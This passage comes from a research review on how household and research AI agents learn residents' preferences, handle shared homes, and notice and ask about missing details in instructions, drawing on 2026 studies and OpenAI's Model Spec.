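| After receiving the true preference | 0.14 | 9.77 | 4.96 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly at finding the preference. All three rows use the same model, instruction and room, and differ only in the source of the preference. Giving GPT-5.5 the true preference removed about 65% of its error. In a separate check, the language models' plans addressed the literal instruction more than 95% of the time, so misreading the request can't explain much of the remaining error.

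The conclusion is very strong for placement, where knowing the user's true preference removed almost all the error. It is weaker for ordering, where 45% of the error remained even when GPT-5.5 knew exactly what the user wanted. A household agent that knows the user likes surfaces cleaned before anything is put away may still get the steps wrong.

A model can also fail at "finding the preference" in two ways, either by not looking for one or by inferring the wrong one. When GPT-5.5 planned directly, its instructions never mentioned preferences. Asking it to state one cut the average error by 6.55, and replacing its answer with the true preference cut the error by only another 2.49. Much of the original error may therefore have come from not looking for a habit that the model could often have found. In support of this, plans improved substantially when Xu and colleagues told models to consider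 the preference but write only the plan. Stating the preference in words brought a smaller additional gain.

With the three episodes, GPT-5.5 named the right preference in 85% of cases, and without them in 50%. The average hides a large difference between the two kinds:

| Preference named correctly by GPT-5.5 | Without the episodes | With the episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | 82.0% | 92.5% |
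| Ordering | 18.7% | 78.0% |

Common sense was thus a good guide to placement in this benchmark, whereas in TidyBot's scenarios it was right less than half the time. The models and scoring differed, but the choice of preferences probably matters too. The more often users depart from common sense, the more an agent can learn by watching them. Researchers chose the users' preferences in both cases, so we can't tell from either result how much an agent would gain by watching a real family.

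With written logs, a model also doesn't have to interpret video. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to watch video, named the preference correctly in 58% of cases. It also had more trouble than GPT-5.5 applying a habit in another room. Its accuracy on ordering was 68% in the room where the episodes took place and 52% in a different one, while GPT-5.5's fell from 87% to 78%. After watching someone wash fruit before cutting it, Gemini often cut the fruit without washing it. The washing is brief and easy to miss on video, but a person who cares about it would notice that the agent had skipped it.

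### Learning what belongs to whom

Some facts about a home are hard to learn by looking. When someone says "put my cup back", the agent needs to know which cup is theirs. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied how people might teach a robot such facts, including who owns an object, what they use it for, where it belongs and whether others may use it. Their system shares the view from the user's smart glasses with a robot, which asks about objects while the user handles them.

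EgoAsk chooses its questions in four steps:

1. It identifies an object in view and lists household tasks in which the robot might later need it, such as fetching a drink.
2. It works out which personal facts could change what the robot does in those tasks, and drops any it already knows.
3. It gives each remaining fact a score from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the user is doing now, and another for usefulness in later tasks, and multiplies the two.
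4. It asks about the fact with the highest product, or stays quiet if every product is zero.

If the user is drinking from a cup, for example, the agent may ask what they usually drink from it. The agent stores the answer with the person, the object and any qualification, so "I only use this cup for water" is recorded as a fact about that user and that cup.

Eighteen people tried three ways of teaching a robot while tidying five objects at a time in a laboratory furnished as a home. In one round they decided what to tell the robot, in another it asked questions after they had finished, and in a third it asked as they worked. On a seven-point scale, the burden of keeping track of what the robot still had to learn averaged 4.67 when people decided what to tell it, 2.87 when it asked afterwards and 2.72 when it asked during the task. Questions during the task also left people with less to recall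 than questions afterwards. They seemed somewhat more disruptive, though the evidence was weak. Overall workload hardly differed between the three, and 11 of the 18 people liked questions during the task best.

One participant realised that the use and usual place of a laptop were things "I basically wouldn't say on my own". Speakers leave out such familiar facts because it doesn't occur to them to teach them. Another participant objected when the robot replied only that it had remembered the answer, because the reply didn't show what the robot had remembered. An agent that says "I'll keep the red mug for your coffee" gives the person a chance to correct it.

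Hu and colleagues measured how teaching the robot felt, but not whether it learned the facts correctly or served anyone better afterwards. Participants had to imagine that the laboratory's objects were their own. Most were students, and all were between 19 and 33. People might find the same questions more intrusive when asked about their own medicine or letters. Abdo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people had strong feelings about robots organising their personal belongings.

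### When several people live there

In all these experiments, each arrangement or set of answers came from one person, real or simulated. In a shared home, a cupboard's arrangement may reflect several people's habits, and an agent that assumes one person arranged it can draw the wrong conclusion.

Suppose Maya always puts the tins in the left cupboard, Ben always puts them in the right, and Maya unpacks the shopping three weeks in four. After eight weeks, the agent has seen six deliveries go left and two go right. If other households use the two cupboards equally often and s = 1, the updating formula gives the left cupboard a probability of 6.5/9, or 72%. This is below the 75% threshold used earlier for acting without asking, so the agent remains unsure even though both residents are perfectly consistent.

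If the agent had recorded who unpacked each time, it would be 93% sure that Maya wants the tins on the left (6.5/7) and 83% sure that Ben wants them on the right (2.5/3). To record this, it would need to see who put the tins away, which raises the same privacy problems as any close observation. It could also ask each of them once.

An agent that sees only the finished cupboard has a harder task. If it looks once, it sees the system of whoever tidied last. If nobody moves the tins after that, ten looks at the shelf should count as one observation.

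Combining evidence from different people can also produce a default that suits nobody. When NeatNet has several example rooms from one user, it averages what it infers from each. If a left-handed person had laid the dining table and a right-handed person had arranged the desk, the average would describe someone with no clear preference for either hand. Similarly, a language model that writes a rule after seeing Maya's shelf sorted by type of food and Ben's by how often he uses things may produce a complicated rule that fits both shelves but that neither person follows.

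Even with a separate, accurate record of each resident's habits, the agent has to decide whose default to use. It could use the speaker's default, the object owner's default or a rule for the whole house.

Following the speaker's preferences fits the idea that an agent acts for a principal, and it works well when the result affects only that person. If Maya asks for tea, the agent should make it as she likes it. For shared storage, however, this rule would move the tins whenever the speaker changed. Suppose Maya prefers the left-hand cupboard and gives the instructions in 39 weeks of the year, while Ben prefers the right-hand one and gives them in the other 13. If each of them goes to their own preferred cupboard for a tin once a week, Ben will look in the wrong place 39 times and Maya 13 times, a total of 52 failed searches. If the tins always go on the left, Ben might look in the wrong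 place three times before he remembers. He may still prefer the right-hand cupboard, but that preference would have to be strong to justify moving the tins every time he gives the instructions.

Following the owner's wishes works well for things that belong to one person, such as a mug, a notebook or medicine. It also protects people who aren't in the room. If Ben tells the agent to clear the table, it shouldn't throw away Maya's notes just because he finds them untidy. But the agent sometimes needs to know more than who owns something. Ben may be happy for guests to use his mug, so EgoAsk treats permission to share as a separate fact. Groceries often have no single owner, and the person who paid for the tins may not be the one who cooks with them.

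A house rule, if there is one, is the best guide to where things go in shared spaces. Residents may have agreed to keep eggs in the fridge, or one of them may have imposed the rule and the others given in. The agent can't tell which happened from where the eggs are kept, but it can usually follow the rule anyway, since moving the eggs would reopen the dispute without anyone having asked for that. If the residents have no rule and keep moving each other's things, they have an unresolved disagreement. The agent should ask them to settle it together, because asking only whoever is home would give that person the decision.

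For soup, none of these three gives a reliable answer, because the people who matter most are those who will eat it. Suppose a vegetarian lives with three meat eaters, one of whom asks for soup for everyone. With the losses used earlier, using beef stock means a loss of 50 for the vegetarian, while leaving it out means a total loss of 6 for the other three. The agent should leave it out, even though the speaker and most of the household would prefer soup with beef stock. If the vegetarian is away that evening, beef stock is fine. The agent therefore needs to know who is coming to dinner as well as what each of them eats.

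### What months of use could change

NeatNet's users spent about five minutes arranging scenes, and EgoAsk's participants spent about an hour in the laboratory. An agent in a kitchen would have to learn over months, and some difficulties would appear only over that longer period.

Simulated preferences leave out much of what makes people hard to learn from. In Preference-based Planning, a program generates each episode to follow a chosen preference, so the episodes never show someone tiring of the preference, breaking it because the fridge is full, or living with a partner who ignores it. Xu and colleagues also give the model three relevant episodes. An agent that had spent six months in a real household would first have to find the relevant episodes among hundreds of deliveries and meals.

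The burden of teaching may grow too. EgoAsk could ask up to three questions about each object, or 15 in a round of five objects. At that rate, a kitchen with 200 different items could prompt 600 questions. People who enjoyed answering questions in a new kind of experiment might not enjoy answering hundreds. But the agent could also learn general rules and need fewer questions over time. Only a longer trial would show which effect was stronger.

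After a few months, an agent that does most of the unpacking will also see mainly its own arrangements in the cupboards. A long trial could deal with this by leaving one delivery in ten for the residents to unpack and comparing what they do with what the agent would have done.

Researchers would also need to interpret the number of corrections carefully. If a household corrects the agent five times in the first month and once in the sixth, the agent may have learned its habits, or the residents may have given up correcting it and started fixing its mistakes themselves. Photographs of the cupboards before and after each delivery would help distinguish these cases by showing any tins that someone had moved back without telling the agent.

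## Whether agents notice what is missing and ask about it

However well an agent learns a household's habits, some instructions will involve a choice it has no record of. The agent must notice this gap before it can decide whether to guess or ask. At least one developer has published rules on this, and experiments from 2026 suggest that models still miss many gaps.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

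OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Different passages support different positions on omitted features.

An example much like the kitchen one shows why an assistant might leave a gap open. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI wants the assistant to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI leaves the model to judge how likely or how serious a mistake must be before it should ask.

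The passage on default instructions is closest to the population default. If someone asks for code and says nothing else, the assistant could explain the code or only supply it. OpenAI thinks it is impractical for a model to work this out from general principles each time, and says that doing so would make the model less predictable. It therefore sets defaults that it believes are helpful in many cases, though not for everyone. Most people may not share the defaults a company believes are helpful, and the experiments on false consensus are a reason to check whether they do.

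Many of these defaults are "guidelines", which context, background knowledge or a user's history can override without the user saying anything. This supports learning personal defaults. Other defaults hold until a user or developer explicitly changes them. A household agent could divide its defaults the same way. It could change where it puts the eggs and tins based on what it observes, but use meat only after someone has said that it is fine.

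When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI also wants the assistant to lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant, allowing for how much time has passed. If a user says "no meat for me" on Monday and asks for soup on Tuesday, the agent should leave out the beef stock.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes the heading "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This too is a guideline, so a user who clearly dislikes questions can override it without saying so. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced that version, compares the company's models to a high-integrity human assistant who tries to understand the user's goals and clarify uncertain details.

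OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise two principles added in September 2025 for agents that act in the world. An agent should stay within a scope of actions, subgoals and costs that the user has agreed to, and it should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. Like prohibitive closure, the first principle would stop a household agent from ordering groceries unasked, but it might still let the agent use beef stock, because implicit agreement counts. The second principle is more useful here because it favours starting the soup in water. OpenAI revised the document again in December 2025 and August 2026, and its summaries of those revisions mention no change to the guidance on clarifying questions.

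OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the document.

### Research agents that answer a different question

Deep research agents search the web many times, read what they find and write a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested what these agents do when a question leaves out something important.

In a study of what people omit, three junior researchers used an agent for two weeks and revised any question whose answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version included information missing from the first. The first version often lacked limits on scope (45% of the 176), precise technical terms (37%) or preferences about the answer (33%), and some lacked more than one.

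Wen and colleagues then had a language model introduce the same kinds of omission into complete questions from three existing test sets, and checked the results by hand. One version of each question left out the scope, such as the time, place or population. Another replaced technical terms with vaguer words, a third left out preferences about the answer, and a fourth combined all the omissions that applied. A separate model scored each answer against the complete question.

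With all the details removed, average scores fell by 60% to 65% on one test set and by 26% to 53% on the other two. Removing only the preferences lowered scores much less. The citations still supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so users would have received a well-sourced answer to a different question. One question asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, the answer shifted towards patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about eczema didn't lower the answer's score, because the agent discussed severe cases anyway.

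The agents seldom asked what the user meant. With all the details removed, they responded as follows, with each range covering the three test sets:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went ahead | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

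A missing scope is closest to the household examples, because scope can include the country or group of people the user has in mind. When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in at most 1.7% of runs on any test set, and the other two agents never asked.

The test gave the agents little reason to ask. Nobody told them that a question might be incomplete, and an agent that asked for clarification ended the run without answering. Such a run presumably scored badly, which may explain part of GPT-5.4's losses. Wen and colleagues classified only the responses to altered questions, so the study doesn't show how often these agents ask when nothing is missing.

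When details were missing, fewer of the agents' search words came from the user's question. In most cases, more of them didn't appear in the question, earlier searches or any document the agent had retrieved. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents relied more on what they had learned in training. The increase was more consistent for a missing scope than for missing terminology. That would make sense if the agents assumed a familiar place or population, as models did with LocQA questions that didn't name a country.

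Wen and colleagues suggest using the share of untraceable words as a warning that information is missing. A developer could have the agent reread the instruction whenever that share rises, even if the agent hasn't noticed a problem. They also want agents to distinguish information they can find by searching from information only the user can give. In the kitchen, an agent can open the cupboards to find the tins, but it has to ask the undecided couple what they want in their soup.

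### Why stated assumptions went with worse answers

In three of the four conditions, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps agents noticed may have left more doubt about what the user wanted than the ones they missed, which may have been mild enough for a plausible guess to work. If so, the result doesn't necessarily count against telling users about assumptions.

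This could happen even if stating an assumption had no effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 questions in 100 have a mild gap, which lowers the score by 10 points, and 20 have a serious one, which lowers it by 40. An agent notices a tenth of the mild gaps and half of the serious ones, and states an assumption whenever it notices a gap. It therefore states an assumption for 8 mild and 10 serious gaps, with an average loss of 27 points. The other 82 questions have an average loss of 14.

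The comparison also pools agents and test sets that differed in how often agents stated assumptions and in how far scores fell, which could widen or narrow the gap. Researchers could test whether stating an assumption does harm by randomly assigning the agent, for each question, to state its assumption or proceed silently. A third group of runs, in which the agent asks a clarifying question and a user answers it, would show how much asking improves on either.

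The scores also don't measure how stating an assumption helps the reader. Someone who sees "I have assumed that you mean bleeding in the lungs" at the top of a report can stop reading and correct the agent if it is wrong. Without that sentence, they may read several pages before realising that the report answers the wrong question, or never realise it. It would help even more if the agent stated the assumption before it began searching.

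### How much is missing

Models are better at noticing gaps when the task suggests that something may be missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested models on 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge (*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, 2026). In most of the problems, the model receives a set of rules and a list of facts it can ask for, and must ask for enough of them to determine the answer.

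They measure how underspecified a problem is by k, the smallest number of facts that is sure to settle it. In one example, an animal can swim and could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will always identify it, and no smaller set of facts will, so k is 3. With luck, a model may need fewer questions, since a yes to gills identifies the shark.

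When Huang and colleagues asked how many facts a logic problem lacked, models answered "none" only 0.6% of the time. But when two or more facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time. With two missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. Models found it even harder to choose the right facts. No model picked exactly the right set for more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or more than 20% with three, and telling models how many were missing helped only modestly. The models could solve the problems once they had the missing facts, so their difficulty was in working out what to ask.

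The research agents missed most of the gaps in their questions, whereas these models almost always noticed that something was missing. The way the researchers posed the problems probably explains much of the difference. The question "How many facts are missing?" suggests that some are, and formal rules show which facts matter, but an instruction like "Make soup" gives no such hint. In the Preference-based Planning tests, models made better plans when told to consider the user's preference. A household agent might therefore do better if it had to list what an instruction leaves open before starting work, though Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the list would often be incomplete.

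In the interactive version, models often stopped asking before they had enough information. For example, an agent might ask whether the principal eats meat, hear "yes", and use beef stock when the principal eats chicken but not beef.

A poor first question mattered less. In logic problems that needed at least two facts, Huang and colleagues compared runs in which the first question was useful with runs in which only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the share of runs that gathered enough information differed by no more than five percentage points between the two groups. In the logic and gene-regulation problems, models also tended to gather more of what they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns. In a kitchen, however, several short exchanges may interrupt the principal more than a single list of questions would.

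In problems based on clinical guidelines, models were also less accurate when they asked questions in the wrong order, even if they eventually gathered every fact they needed. Likewise, an agent should ask whether someone eats meat before asking whether they prefer beef or chicken stock.

A good final answer doesn't prove that a model asked good questions. In an earlier medical test that Huang and colleagues examined, one model answered 60% to 70% of cases correctly before asking anything. They therefore repeated each of their own problems with every possible hidden answer, so that always guessing the most likely one would not help.

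### Training a model to ask

If models choose their questions badly, a developer can reward them for choosing well. Pranav and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to ask about requests for pictures:

1. A language model splits a very detailed description of a photograph into separate details, such as the colour of a car.
2. The program removes between 1 and 15 of them, favouring important ones, and a model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
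3. The assistant asks questions one at a time. A simulated user, played by another model, has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes its own description of the picture, and a judging model checks which of the removed details it contains.

The reward is the share of removed details that the assistant recovers:

r = (1/k) Σ_i χ_i(y)

Here k is the number of removed details, y is the assistant's description, and χ_i(y) is 1 if the description contains removed detail i and 0 if not. An assistant that recovers six of eight details gets a reward of 0.75. The program runs each request 32 times and compares each reward with the average for that request. Details the assistant can guess every time raise all 32 rewards equally, so the training favours questions that bring in new information.

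In tests with a simulated user who answered one question per missing detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one recovered 78.2%. When the assistants couldn't ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so the improvement came from asking rather than from better guesses.

Pranav and colleagues then ran a preregistered study, meaning that they published the plan in advance. They analysed 456 rounds by 76 people, after slightly relaxing an exclusion rule in a way that affected three participants. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Everyone did three rounds with each assistant. The averages per round were:

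| | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Gain in the text's similarity to the full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 8 min 54 s | 7 min 20 s |

The gains measure how much the questions improved the result over what the participant's first request would have produced, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Training roughly doubled the gains, but they were still small, perhaps because the first requests were already detailed, with a median length of 74 words. The study doesn't show whether participants preferred the resulting pictures.

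It also isn't clear why people answered fewer questions from the trained assistant. Pranav and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, so some people may have tired of them sooner. Either way, participants got a closer match in less time.

In the human study, both assistants asked a question at every turn and the participant decided when to stop, so the study didn't test whether the assistant could tell when to ask. In the simulations where the trained assistants could decide when to stop, they tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per missing detail. Training on this reward was therefore better at teaching the model which questions to ask than when to stop.

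### Users who don't know what they left out

Every user in these trials had something definite to report. Pranav and colleagues' participants could look at the photograph throughout, and the programs or models that answered Huang and colleagues' questions held the missing facts. The trials therefore leave out people who form a preference only when they see the options, and people whose settled preference is so familiar that they don't think of it as one. Asked how to store the eggs, someone who has only ever seen them refrigerated might reply "just put them away properly", which doesn't tell the agent where the eggs go.

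Removing details from a description can't fully reproduce the gaps in real instructions, because the training program can only hide what somebody wrote down, and people rarely write down what they take for granted. A description of a kitchen might mention a basket of eggs but not that the family would be annoyed to find them in the fridge.

Wen and colleagues started from real omissions, but only ones that people later noticed. The junior researchers saw a disappointing answer, realised what they had left out and stated it. If an answer was based on a wrong assumption about the country and the researcher didn't notice, the conversation logs contained no correction to study.

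None of the trials varied the user's culture. Pranav and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, and most of the questions in Wen and colleagues' study were in English. The trials therefore can't show whether an agent overlooks more gaps when the user's habits differ from those it learned in training.

A better test would keep the instruction the same and change the person who gave it. The study of written household instructions proposed earlier could supply the material, if researchers ran it in several countries and included households with unusual habits in each. The test could then work as follows:

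1. Find out what each person would accept by showing them photographs of finished kitchens and lists of soup ingredients, and asking what they would change. This can reveal a preference that the person would never have thought to state.
2. Pick an instruction that people from different households wrote in nearly the same words. Give it to the agent in a copy of each household's kitchen, so that the right action changes but the wording doesn't.
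3. Ask for a list of what the instruction leaves open in half of the runs, chosen at random. Comparing the two halves would show whether making the list helps the agent notice gaps.
4. Record whether the agent looks for evidence, asks, states an assumption or goes ahead silently, and let the real person answer any questions.
5. Show the person the result and ask what they would correct and how much they would mind.

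Some runs should use complete instructions, to show how often the agent asks about things the instructions already specify. The sample should also include enough homes that keep eggs out of the fridge. Otherwise, an agent that always refrigerates eggs will score well without noticing that the instructions don't say where to put them.

The main comparison would be between how often the agent asks and how often its guess would be wrong. Suppose the place where it usually puts eggs is wrong in 10% of homes in one country and 40% in another. If it asks in 20% of homes in both countries, it isn't adjusting its questions to the risk of a mistake. Within a country, it has no reason to treat two households differently until it sees evidence of where one of them keeps eggs, such as an egg basket on the counter. After that, it should need to ask less often.

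Researchers could also vary how the agent words its question. Someone who has never considered an alternative may answer "Where do the eggs go?" with only "the usual place." "Shall I put the eggs in the fridge or leave them in the basket?" shows that there is a choice, but it might lead people to pick one of the two when they would have preferred the pantry. Researchers should ask each household again a week later, because some people will discover a wrong choice only when they next look for the eggs.
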